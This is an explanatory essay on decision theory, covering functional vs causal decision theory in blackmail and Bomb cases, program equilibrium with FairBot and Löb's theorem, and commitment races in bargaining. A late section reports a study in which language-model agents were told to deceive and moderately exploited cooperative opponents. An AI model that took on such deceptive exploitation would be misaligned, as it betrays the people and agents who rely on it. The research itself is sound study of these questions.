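An FDT agent that varies one output at a time may expect to pay if the demand comes by telephone or post. It then calculates that refusing by email would raise its expected loss from 100 to 116.7, so it pays by email, and the same reasoning leads it to pay in the other two cases. An agent that ranks policies refuses, as would an agent that ignored how the demand arrived and so had only one output to choose.

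### When the forecast can be wrong

So far, refusing has cost nothing in counterfactual blackmail, because a perfect predictor never threatens an agent that would refuse. Suppose instead that the researcher's forecast is wrong with probability e, whatever the agent's policy. An agent that refuses then faces the virus with probability e and has an expected loss of 150e. An agent that pays faces it with probability 1 − e and has an expected loss of 100(1 − e). Refusing is better when

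150e < 100(1 − e), or e < 0.4

so the researcher doesn't have to be a very good predictor. At e = 0.1, refusing has an expected loss of $15 million and paying has one of $90 million.

More generally, refusing is better when e/(1 − e) is less than the demand divided by the threatened loss. A small demand backed by a large threat is therefore worth paying unless the blackmailer is very accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the blackmailer makes mistakes only about agents that would refuse. With $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000, an error rate of 0.09% gives refusal an expected loss of $900, so an FDT agent refuses. At 0.11% the expected loss is $1,100, and it pays. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.011%, apparently a slip.)

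These calculations assume that the blackmailer's way of deciding is fixed. They would change if she also chose a policy, such as threatening everyone regardless of her forecasts.

### A loss in the only situation that is real

At e = 0.1, one in ten agents that refuse will find that the researcher has released the virus anyway. Such an agent knows that the threat is real and that paying would save it $50 million. Its policy prevents the threat in other situations but not in this one. If it will never face another blackmailer, it is hard to see why it should accept the larger loss.

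With a perfect predictor, a defender of refusal can reply that this situation never arises. That reply fails in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega flips a fair coin, asks the agent for $10 on tails, and on heads gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But half of the agents with a policy of paying see tails and lose $10, even if Omega never makes a mistake.

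An agent that expected many more tosses would have an ordinary reason to pay now, if Omega's later forecasts depended on what it did. But the disagreement is about an agent that has seen tails and knows there will be no more tosses.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a case in which many people do approve of accepting a known loss. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. An agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with $990,000 for an agent that wouldn't. But CDT and EDT agents would keep the $1,000 once they reached the city, since they would already be safe. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind.

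Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in another setting, and that intuitions which change with the setting deserve little trust. They also recognise that the hitchhiker case has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. The case also differs from counterfactual mugging in who benefits. A hitchhiker who pays is alive because they are someone who pays, so the same person receives the benefit and bears the cost in the same course of events. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands tails, nobody has received the $100. One can therefore consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega.

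They also argue that an FDT agent's hypotheticals are no stranger than a CDT agent's. An FDT agent holding a blackmail letter imagines that if it refused, it would never have received the letter. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor imagines doing something the predictor failed to foresee. Both are impossible, so the argument is fair when the predictor is perfect. But when she can make mistakes, the CDT agent is imagining something that could happen, while the FDT agent is still imagining that the letter in its hand might not be there.

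### A dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the objection with a blackmailer who demands only $1. The victim has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and a single payment will keep it secret. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but fallible predictor, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He answers the argument that a refuser probably wouldn't have been blackmailed by writing, "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that this isn't much of an argument, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

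A commenter correctly objected that an FDT agent would pay if the demand were small enough, given the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 only when the error rate is below about 1 in 100,000. Schwarz answered that he needs only one possible case in which the blackmailer is that reliable. He is right, because FDT's recommendation is no easier to accept when the case is rarer.

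Much of the exchange is about what it means for one theory to do better than another. In the virus example with e = 0.1, agents that refuse lose an average of $15 million, and agents that pay lose an average of $90 million. Among agents that face the virus, refusing costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gets better results in a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, and CDT generally wins by that test. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one. Choosing a test largely repeats the original disagreement, because ignoring how a problem came about amounts to updating on the fact that it has arisen.

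Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma. This excludes problems in which a tyrant punishes anyone who follows FDT. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the contents of the box are outside the agent's control.

Schwarz also suggests making a CDT agent resist blackmail by giving it some pride. If the trading agent values defying the researcher at more than $50 million, refusing becomes its best action even after she releases the virus, so she doesn't release it. This works in retro blackmail too, as long as the pride is in the original code. A commenter complained that this approach blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies. A proud agent would still refuse even when the researcher's error rate is 45%, although paying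 would then lose it less money on average. Schwarz's agent would also take both transparent boxes, which doesn't worry him because such situations practically never arise.

A more technical criticism is that an FDT agent considering whether to refuse doesn't evaluate what would happen if it refused. In counterfactual blackmail, it looks only at a scenario in which it receives no threat and so has nothing to refuse. Schwarz points out that this can't be what would happen if the agent refused, since it is trivially true that if the agent refused, it would refuse. He suggests that the agent should instead suppose that FDT outputs "refuse" for this problem. Ranking policies avoids the difficulty, because an agent can have the policy "refuse if threatened" without ever being threatened. Policies therefore make the reasoning easier to state, even where they don't change the decision.

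In another of Schwarz's examples, which has no blackmailer, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so an FDT agent in his position has children. A commenter objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, since the father's own existence didn't depend on it as the son's does. Schwarz replied that the son only has to *believe* it was the same. The example is awkward for FDT because the son gives up his happiness to secure an existence he already has.

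### The bomb

The best-known example comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't influence anyone else.

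FDT recommends Left, even though the agent can see the bomb there. Under the prior, an agent that would take Left dies with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent that would take Right pays $100. Left is therefore better unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶.

MacAskill argues that this violates his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that an agent certain of its situation and of each action's outcome should take the action with the highest utility. Paying Omega after tails also violates the principle, as does leaving $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Bomb therefore has higher stakes but doesn't add a new kind of disagreement. Anyone who accepts the principle has already rejected updateless choice, but the principle's appeal, like that of Schwarz's $1 example, is still evidence against the theory.

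Defenders of FDT compare an agent that takes Left to a gambler who lost an excellent bet. The odds were a trillion trillion to one in the agent's favour, and losing doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. But a gambler who has lost has no choice left to make, while the agent in front of the boxes can still take Right. Defenders need a reason for the agent to take Left anyway, and MacAskill considers the odds before it saw the bomb irrelevant to that choice.

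In another reply, a LessWrong user called dxu argued that the person receiving the threat in Schwarz's blackmail example could be a hypothetical version of the victim rather than the real one, and that their decision whether to pay determines which they are. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

The argument is strongest if the predictor runs a conscious simulation that can't tell whether it is the real agent. Suppose the researcher with the virus predicts this way, and the agent chooses by the causal effects of its actions, updates on the message and cares about the real agent's money. If the agent expects its other instance to pay, it is equally likely to be simulated or real. Paying costs 100 either way. Refusing costs nothing if it is simulated and 150 if it is real, an average of 75, so it refuses. If it expects its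 other instance to refuse, it concludes that it must be the simulation, and again refuses.

The same reasoning doesn't settle Bomb, even if the simulation also sees a bomb. An agent that expects its other instance to take Right thinks it has an even chance of being real, and won't risk death to save $100. An agent that expects its other instance to take Left is almost certain to be the simulation and takes Left, so both choices are stable. An agent that cares only about whichever instance it happens to be takes Right either way, because a simulation gains nothing by saving someone else $100.

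Later posts have refined the case without ending the dispute. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* makes the boxes transparent and specifies that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The original left it unclear whether the simulated agent also read the note. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by assuming that the agent's choice and the prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure. A critic can accept this dependence and still deny that it should guide an agent that can already see how the prediction turned out.

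MacAskill also questions how often the dependence exists. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and could do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. He adds that a small change in how a predictor works could therefore change FDT's recommendation abruptly, but the same is true of any theory that maximises expected utility, since all of them have thresholds like e = 0.4. His first point matters more for blackmail. If the researcher releases her virus because most trading agents pay, and those agents run unrelated programs, one agent's output has no effect on her decision. An FDT agent then pays, whether it ranks actions or policies, so the researcher does better than she would have by reading its code.

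## Programs that read each other's code

The blackmailer could read the agent's code, but the agent could not read hers. Suppose instead that both players are programs, and each receives the other's code before it acts. Each player's observation is the other's program, and its policy assigns an action to every program it might meet. Two such players can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even if they are not copies of each other.

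### Policies that respond to policies

The game theorist Nigel Howard was probably the first to study conditional moves of this kind systematically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. He built a hierarchy of *metagames* on top of the ordinary dilemma. If player 2 can respond to player 1's action, player 2 has 2² = 4 policies: always cooperate, always defect, imitate player 1, or do the opposite. In this metagame, the only equilibrium is still mutual defection.

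At the next level, player 1 can respond to player 2's policy. It has to assign an action to each of the four, so it has 2⁴ = 16 policies of its own. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, player 1 gets:

| Player 2's policy | If player 1 cooperates | If player 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 |
| Imitate | 2 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 3 |

Player 1 does best by cooperating with an imitator and defecting against everyone else. Against that policy, player 2 gets 2 by imitating, 1 by always defecting, and 0 from either of its other two policies. It therefore imitates, and both cooperate. Three of the 64 possible policy pairs are equilibria. Two produce mutual cooperation, and in the third both players always defect. Howard found that a cooperative equilibrium also exists at every higher level.

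In *Prisoner's dilemma*, Howard (1976) calls the solution "descriptive, not normative", meaning that it is not advice to players. Robinson (1975) had argued in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma* that metagames leave the original paradox unsolved, since two players who are individually rational still do worse than two who are not. According to the encyclopedia, it is also unclear how the players would settle which level to play at, or which of them should be the imitator. And if a policy is only an intention, player 2 has no reason to expect player 1 to carry it out once defecting would be better for player 1.

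The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided the last problem by treating a conditional policy as a program, which cannot depart from the policy later. But programs that respond to each other directly, without Howard's levels, can fail to reach a decision. For example, if one program imitates its opponent and the other does the opposite of its opponent, no pair of actions satisfies both.

### Cooperating only with a copy

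The simplest approach is to compare the two programs as text without running either. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a game in which each player submits a program that can read all the submitted programs. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the original pair is a program equilibrium.

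Tennenholtz extends the trick to any game with any number of players. Each program specifies a target action for every player, which may be random, and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program. The punishment minimizes the best payoff the deviator can get. He proves that a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could reach it through some choice of possibly random actions and it gives each player at least as much as that player could get while being punished.

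In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment level is 1, because a player can always defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore possible, but so are many lopsided arrangements. If player 1 cooperates 60% of the time and player 2 always cooperates, player 1 gets 2.4 on average and player 2 gets 1.2. Player 2 accepts this because any other program would get at most 1. The outcome where player 2 always cooperates and player 1 never does is impossible, because player 2 would get 0.

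The method is fragile because the programs must match character for character. In an interview by Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space would prevent cooperation. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. As Oesterheld remembers it, many programs in an early tournament looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

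### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more robust program would examine what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is worded. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies *FairBot*, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs encoded as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

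Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This isn't obvious, since an endless regress, or a failed search followed by mutual defection, might seem likely. They cooperate because of a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*: if arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. This is surprising because the premise looks harmless, as if it only expressed trust in proofs, but arithmetic can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when P is a contradiction, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

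Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The first FairBot's code guarantees that if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
2. The second FairBot's code guarantees that if there is a proof of A, then B is true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of A and a proof of B.
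4. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. Arithmetic can prove step 4, because steps 1 to 3 only require reading the code and some elementary logic.
6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
7. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

The theorem has a short proof that shows how the circularity is resolved. Logicians can construct a statement S that is equivalent to "if there is a proof of S, then P". Suppose S has a proof. Then we can also prove that S has a proof, and combining these two proofs gives a proof of P. By the theorem's premise, P is then true. So if there is a proof of S, then P. This is equivalent to S, so we have proved S, and P follows.

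The seven steps don't require the two programs to be identical. FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and so do many pairs that use different axioms. A real program must stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots still cooperate when they check only proofs up to a certain length, as long as that limit is large enough. If it is too small for any useful proof, both defect.

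The outcome depends on which action a program tries to prove its opponent will take. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares the length-limited FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two mirror-image programs defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. By Löb's theorem, either kind of program finds the proof it searches for when it plays a copy of itself, and the mirror image searches for a proof of defection.

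FairBot's mirror image is the same program with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. When the two meet, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. The outcome was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. Exchanging the two words turns each program into the other and any proof into an equally long proof, so the programs must take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

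FairBot's main fault is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it can easily prove that this opponent will cooperate. It gets 2 when it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues fix this with *PrudentBot*, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows the payoff to the program in each row.

| | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
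|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot's extra test requires stronger axioms. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because its proof search fails, and proving that the search fails requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. It is an open question whether a program with a limit on proof length could fit such a proof within the same limit.

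Barasz and colleagues address the possible objection that PrudentBot takes advantage of a trusting opponent. They argue that almost anything can be described as an unconditional cooperator. For example, a cold virus could be said to cooperate with its host by not mutating into something worse, but people don't infect their friends in return.

### Running the other program

Oesterheld doubts that one could prove much about the programs people actually use. A program could instead run its opponent's program and copy what it does, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever acts.

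Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end. It always ends in "cooperate", and every program further up copies that answer, so both players always cooperate. At ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

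An opponent that cooperates with probability p faces cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Its expected payoff is

2(ε + (1 − ε)p) + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

which rises with p whenever ε is below one half. Full cooperation is then the best reply, so two players who submit this program are in equilibrium. Unlike FairBot, the program gives a little away to defectors. At ε = 0.05, an unconditional defector gets 1.1 and the program gets 0.95. It also shares FairBot's fault of cooperating with an unconditional cooperator.

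Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round. He shows that one can turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for one-shot games in the same way.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, explains that the method breaks down when a program has to run more than one simulation, as happens with three or more players. With three players, each run that doesn't stop would start two more. At ε = 0.05, each run would start 1.9 new ones on average, so the total may grow forever. Cooper and colleagues design programs that use a shared source of randomness, and prove a version of Tennenholtz's theorem for them. Without shared randomness,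 simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

### Proof in place of shared reasoning

FDT's argument for cooperating with a copy assumes that one computation determines both outputs, and nobody has a general method for establishing this. FairBot doesn't need that assumption because it derives its opponent's action from the opponent's code, even if a stranger with different goals and a different decision theory wrote that code. FairBot also doesn't have to work out what would follow if it gave a different output, which is one of the harder parts of FDT.

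It avoids these problems by leaving the choice to the programmer. FairBot applies a rule and doesn't calculate expected utilities. The person who submits it may follow CDT. If the other player has submitted FairBot, submitting FairBot causes the other program to cooperate and yields 2, while submitting a program that defects yields 1. A causal hypothetical is enough here because the opponent reads the policy after the programmer has fixed it. It was also enough for an updateless CDT agent facing a blackmailer who had not yet read its code.

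Pairing FairBot with an agent that reasons for itself allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. A CDT agent that ranks actions treats FairBot's move as fixed, so it defects. FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, so both get 1. An FDT agent calculates that if it outputs "cooperate", FairBot can prove this and will cooperate too, for a payoff of 2, while outputting "defect" yields 1. It therefore cooperates, provided that FairBot can analyse its reasoning well enough to complete the proof. An unconditional cooperator's move does not depend on the FDT agent's output, so the FDT agent defects against it, which makes its behaviour closer to PrudentBot's than to FairBot's.

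Players that rely on proofs about an opponent need access to its code, but copies of the same player do not. Duclaux and colleagues prove that reading code makes no difference if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. If each player submits a single program, the equilibrium outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game's equilibria in which no player randomises, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing a program on sample inputs has the same weakness if the program can distinguish the tests from the real game.

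They also simulated intermediate cases, using eight programs that receive a signal giving only a probability for each program the opponent might be. Each program cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and signals based on how similarly programs behave, full cooperation first became an equilibrium when the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. With signals based on how similar the programs' code is, 7% was enough. Raising the threshold to 0.8 raised the 14% figure to 48%, and programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

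### Many solutions and no best one

Slepnev, who complained about a zoo of solutions, has worked in this area himself. Barasz and colleagues credit him with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. Their paper supports part of his complaint by showing that no program can be best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Against this opponent, X gets at most 1, while an unconditional defector gets 3.

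Programs that react to their opponent's text seem unfair, much like the tyrant who punishes followers of FDT, but excluding them still leaves no program that does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues consider programs that act only on what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour. If two of these ever behave differently, a third program of the same kind cooperates with one and defects against the other. The paper leaves open whether a weaker standard could pick out a best program.

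Tennenholtz's theorem adds to the zoo by allowing a continuous range of equilibrium payoffs. Even a short list of programs has several kinds of equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the outcome for every pair in their set of eight, which includes FairBot and its mirror image, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can build the rest, and these fell into three groups:

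| Group | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| A mixture of three programs | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Mutual defection | 0 | 0 |

They then simulated populations of the eight programs, in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every random starting population ended in full cooperation. Some ended with FairBot alone, but most ended with a mixture of FairBot, an unconditional cooperator and a version of tit for tat, which all cooperate with one another. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two of the original pairings depend on an open question about proof lengths. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, 95.9% of the eight-program populations reached full cooperation.

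These results depend on which programs the researchers included, but they suggest that having many solutions does little harm in the symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Most of the populations never settled on a single best program, and doing so wasn't necessary. Programs built on different principles can also cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBot and Oesterheld's simulation-based program cooperate with each other and that the pair is an equilibrium.

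Slepnev's complaint is stronger in games that have several good outcomes and players who disagree about which is best. Barasz and colleagues say that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn such a game into a coordination or bargaining problem, without indicating how to solve it. Two programs could each be ready to cooperate on terms that the other rejects.

### Programs written by language models

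Until recently, people had to write these programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write them. The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. Given the code of one strategy, a model had to predict whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't relying on labels such as "tit for tat". These are 2025 models, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

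In the writing test, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program. The programs then played ten rounds of a game, each with access to the other's code. Each agent then saw its opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program. This happened ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 for each coin it takes, but loses 2 whenever the opponent takes a coin of the player's colour.

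The deceptive agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents. In simulations of a changing population based on the average payoffs, the Coin Game always ended with only the plain payoff maximisers. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten versions, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved to simpler programs resembling tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. The agents still took account of the opponent's code when they rewrote their own between games. A second model judged that only 9.9% of the later versions showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

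This makes the experiment a weak test of program equilibrium, because players in a ten-round game can reward and punish each other without reading any code. FairBot cooperates even in a single round, when there are no earlier moves to respond to. A one-shot version would show whether language models write programs that cooperate because of what they find in the opponent's code.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. This would replace FairBot's proof with a model's judgement of what the code will do, which is far more practical but doesn't carry FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. Language models can also help write proofs. Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check all their results, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines this took, in about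 two months. The researchers still established how the programs behave by reasoning about them rather than running them, because FairBot's search through every possible proof would take far too long.

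## Two bargainers who each fix a policy

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but when a game has several good outcomes, they still have to settle on one. In a *demand game*, for example, Alice and Bob each demand a whole number of units from 1 to 9. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Any two demands that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose each player picks a policy that the other can predict. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

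| Alice's policy | Bob always demands 9 | Bob always demands 5 | Bob demands what Alice leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand 9 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 and 1 |
| Always demand 5 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Demand what Bob leaves | 1 and 9 | 5 and 5 | Undetermined |

The last entry is undetermined because each player waits for the other. Assume that two such players would settle on 5 each.

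The policy "demand 9 whatever happens" earns 9 against a responsive opponent and nothing against itself. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is responsive with probability r and otherwise always demands 9. Demanding 9 is worth 9r to her, being responsive is worth 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r, and always demanding 5 is worth 5r. She should therefore demand 9 whenever r is above one fifth. If Bob has similar beliefs about her, both demand 9 and get nothing.

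A population of such players would be stable only if 80% of them always demanded 9. In that population, both sides would get nothing in 64% of meetings, and the average payoff would be 1.8.

### The race to commit

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer first offers a responder part of $10. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts $1 because accepting leaves it $1 richer. An EDT responder also accepts, because the offer has already been made and refusing would only be evidence that it will get nothing. A proposer who knows this offers $1.

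Updateless agents refuse bad bargains in this game, according to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*. They may even impose a bad bargain on the other player. *Ultimatum Game* describes a proof-searching updateless responder facing a CDT proposer that can predict it. The responder can prove that a policy of rejecting anything below $9 will bring it $9, because the proposer will foresee the refusals and offer that much. This works only because the proposer adapts to the responder's policy. When both players are updateless, each wants the other to adapt, and neither has an obvious way to commit first.

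Daniel Kokotajlo called this the *commitment races* problem in 2019. The player who fixes a policy first gains, provided that the other learns of it before choosing. Merely thinking about what Bob will do gives Alice information, and if her choice depends on that information, Bob can exploit the dependence by predicting it, so he can be "first" without acting earlier in time. Alice and Bob therefore each have a reason to commit before thinking much about the other, which is also when they are most likely to commit to something foolish.

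*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that both demand 60% of a resource. They clash because each can lock in its demand before it can check what the other has done. An AI could try to avoid this with an escape clause, demanding 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible commitment. But it may leave the clause out because it expects that anyone who saw it would demand more and wait for the AI to back down.

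The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the race by not simulating the other side until it had committed. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The remaining, weaker claim is that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed solution could keep the overlap from ending in disaster.

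### Different priors and different programs

Scoring policies by the prior doesn't stop the race, because the prior includes a guess about how the other player will respond. If r is one half in Alice's prior, always demanding 9 is worth 4.5 and being responsive is worth 3. Bob may make the same calculation about Alice. Both then demand 9 and get nothing, although each chose the better policy by their own prior. An agent that updates would take the remaining 1 after learning that the other had committed to 9, but an updateless agent can still demand 9 because that policy scored better under its prior.

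Logical dependence helps if the players are exact copies with no role numbers, because they must make the same demand and the best shared demand is 5. Strangers may run different procedures. Suppose Alice gives probability s to Bob running the same procedure as her, in which case he will demand whatever she demands. Otherwise she expects him to take what she leaves. Demanding 9 is worth 9(1 − s) and demanding 5 is worth 5, so she still demands 9 unless s exceeds 4/9. Bob's designers may have given him a different estimate of s, or a procedure that doesn't use s at all.

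Bargaining can fail even when neither player is greedy. If Alice believes that 6 units is her fair share and Bob believes that 5 is his, their demands add up to 11. Each will think the other's demand is unfair, and each may have resolved never to reward unfair demands.

### Refusing often enough to deter

Yudkowsky's remedy is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose Bob thinks 5 units each is fair. If Alice demands d units, where d is more than 5, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/d. Her expected payoff is then slightly below 5, so she gains nothing by demanding more than 5.

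| Alice's demand | Bob's chance of accepting must be below | Most that Bob can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.3% | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71.4% | 2.14 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| 9 | 55.6% | 0.56 |

If Bob accepts a demand of 9 with probability 0.55, for instance, Alice expects 4.95 and Bob expects 0.55. If Bob accepted every demand, Alice would have a reason to ask for 9. If he instead refused every demand he considered unfair, even the smallest disagreement about fairness would leave both with nothing. When Alice asks for 6 because she honestly thinks it fair, the pair loses a sixth of the total on average under Yudkowsky's rule, instead of all of it.

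People behave somewhat like this. *Ultimatum Game* reports one set of results in which responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. A proposer facing them would expect $4.80 from an even split, $4.74 from offering $4, and only $1.80 from offering $1. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 so often (92%) that offering it earned the proposer $5.52 on average, more than an even split.

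According to *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky's proposal, which loses some value, was a response to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always reach an efficient outcome while giving players no incentive to lie about their utilities. Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, and in the discussion there Armstrong suggested a way to lose less. Each player would receive what the other considers that player's fair share. If Alice favours 6 for herself and 4 for Bob, and Bob favours 5 each, Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 4.

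Both do better here under Armstrong's version than under Yudkowsky's rule, which gives Alice slightly less than 5 and Bob about 3.3. But under Armstrong's version, Alice's opinion about fairness affects only Bob's payoff, so she could cut his share out of spite, or to threaten him, without losing anything herself. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she loses at least a little for every unit she moves away from what Bob thinks is fair, and that deterrent seems worth the lower payoffs.

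Whether the rule works also depends on the other responders. Suppose a proportion q are pushovers who accept anything, and the rest, like Bob, accept a demand for 9 only 55% of the time. The demand then earns 4.95 + 4.05q on average, which exceeds 5 once q is above 1/81. Bob can compensate by refusing more often. With 10% pushovers, he would have to accept less than about 51% of the time. Once more than 5/9 of responders are pushovers, the demand earns more than 5 on average even if he always refuses it.

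More fundamentally, Bob's policy deters only someone who takes it into account. If Alice locked in 9 before learning anything about him, his refusals don't change what she does, and they lower his own expected payoff from 1 to 0.55. A commenter on CLR's agenda thought that smart agents would solve bargaining with such a policy. Anthony DiGiovanni, the agenda's author, agreed that threatening someone known to have such a policy is irrational, but replied that the threatener may have committed while expecting a different one.

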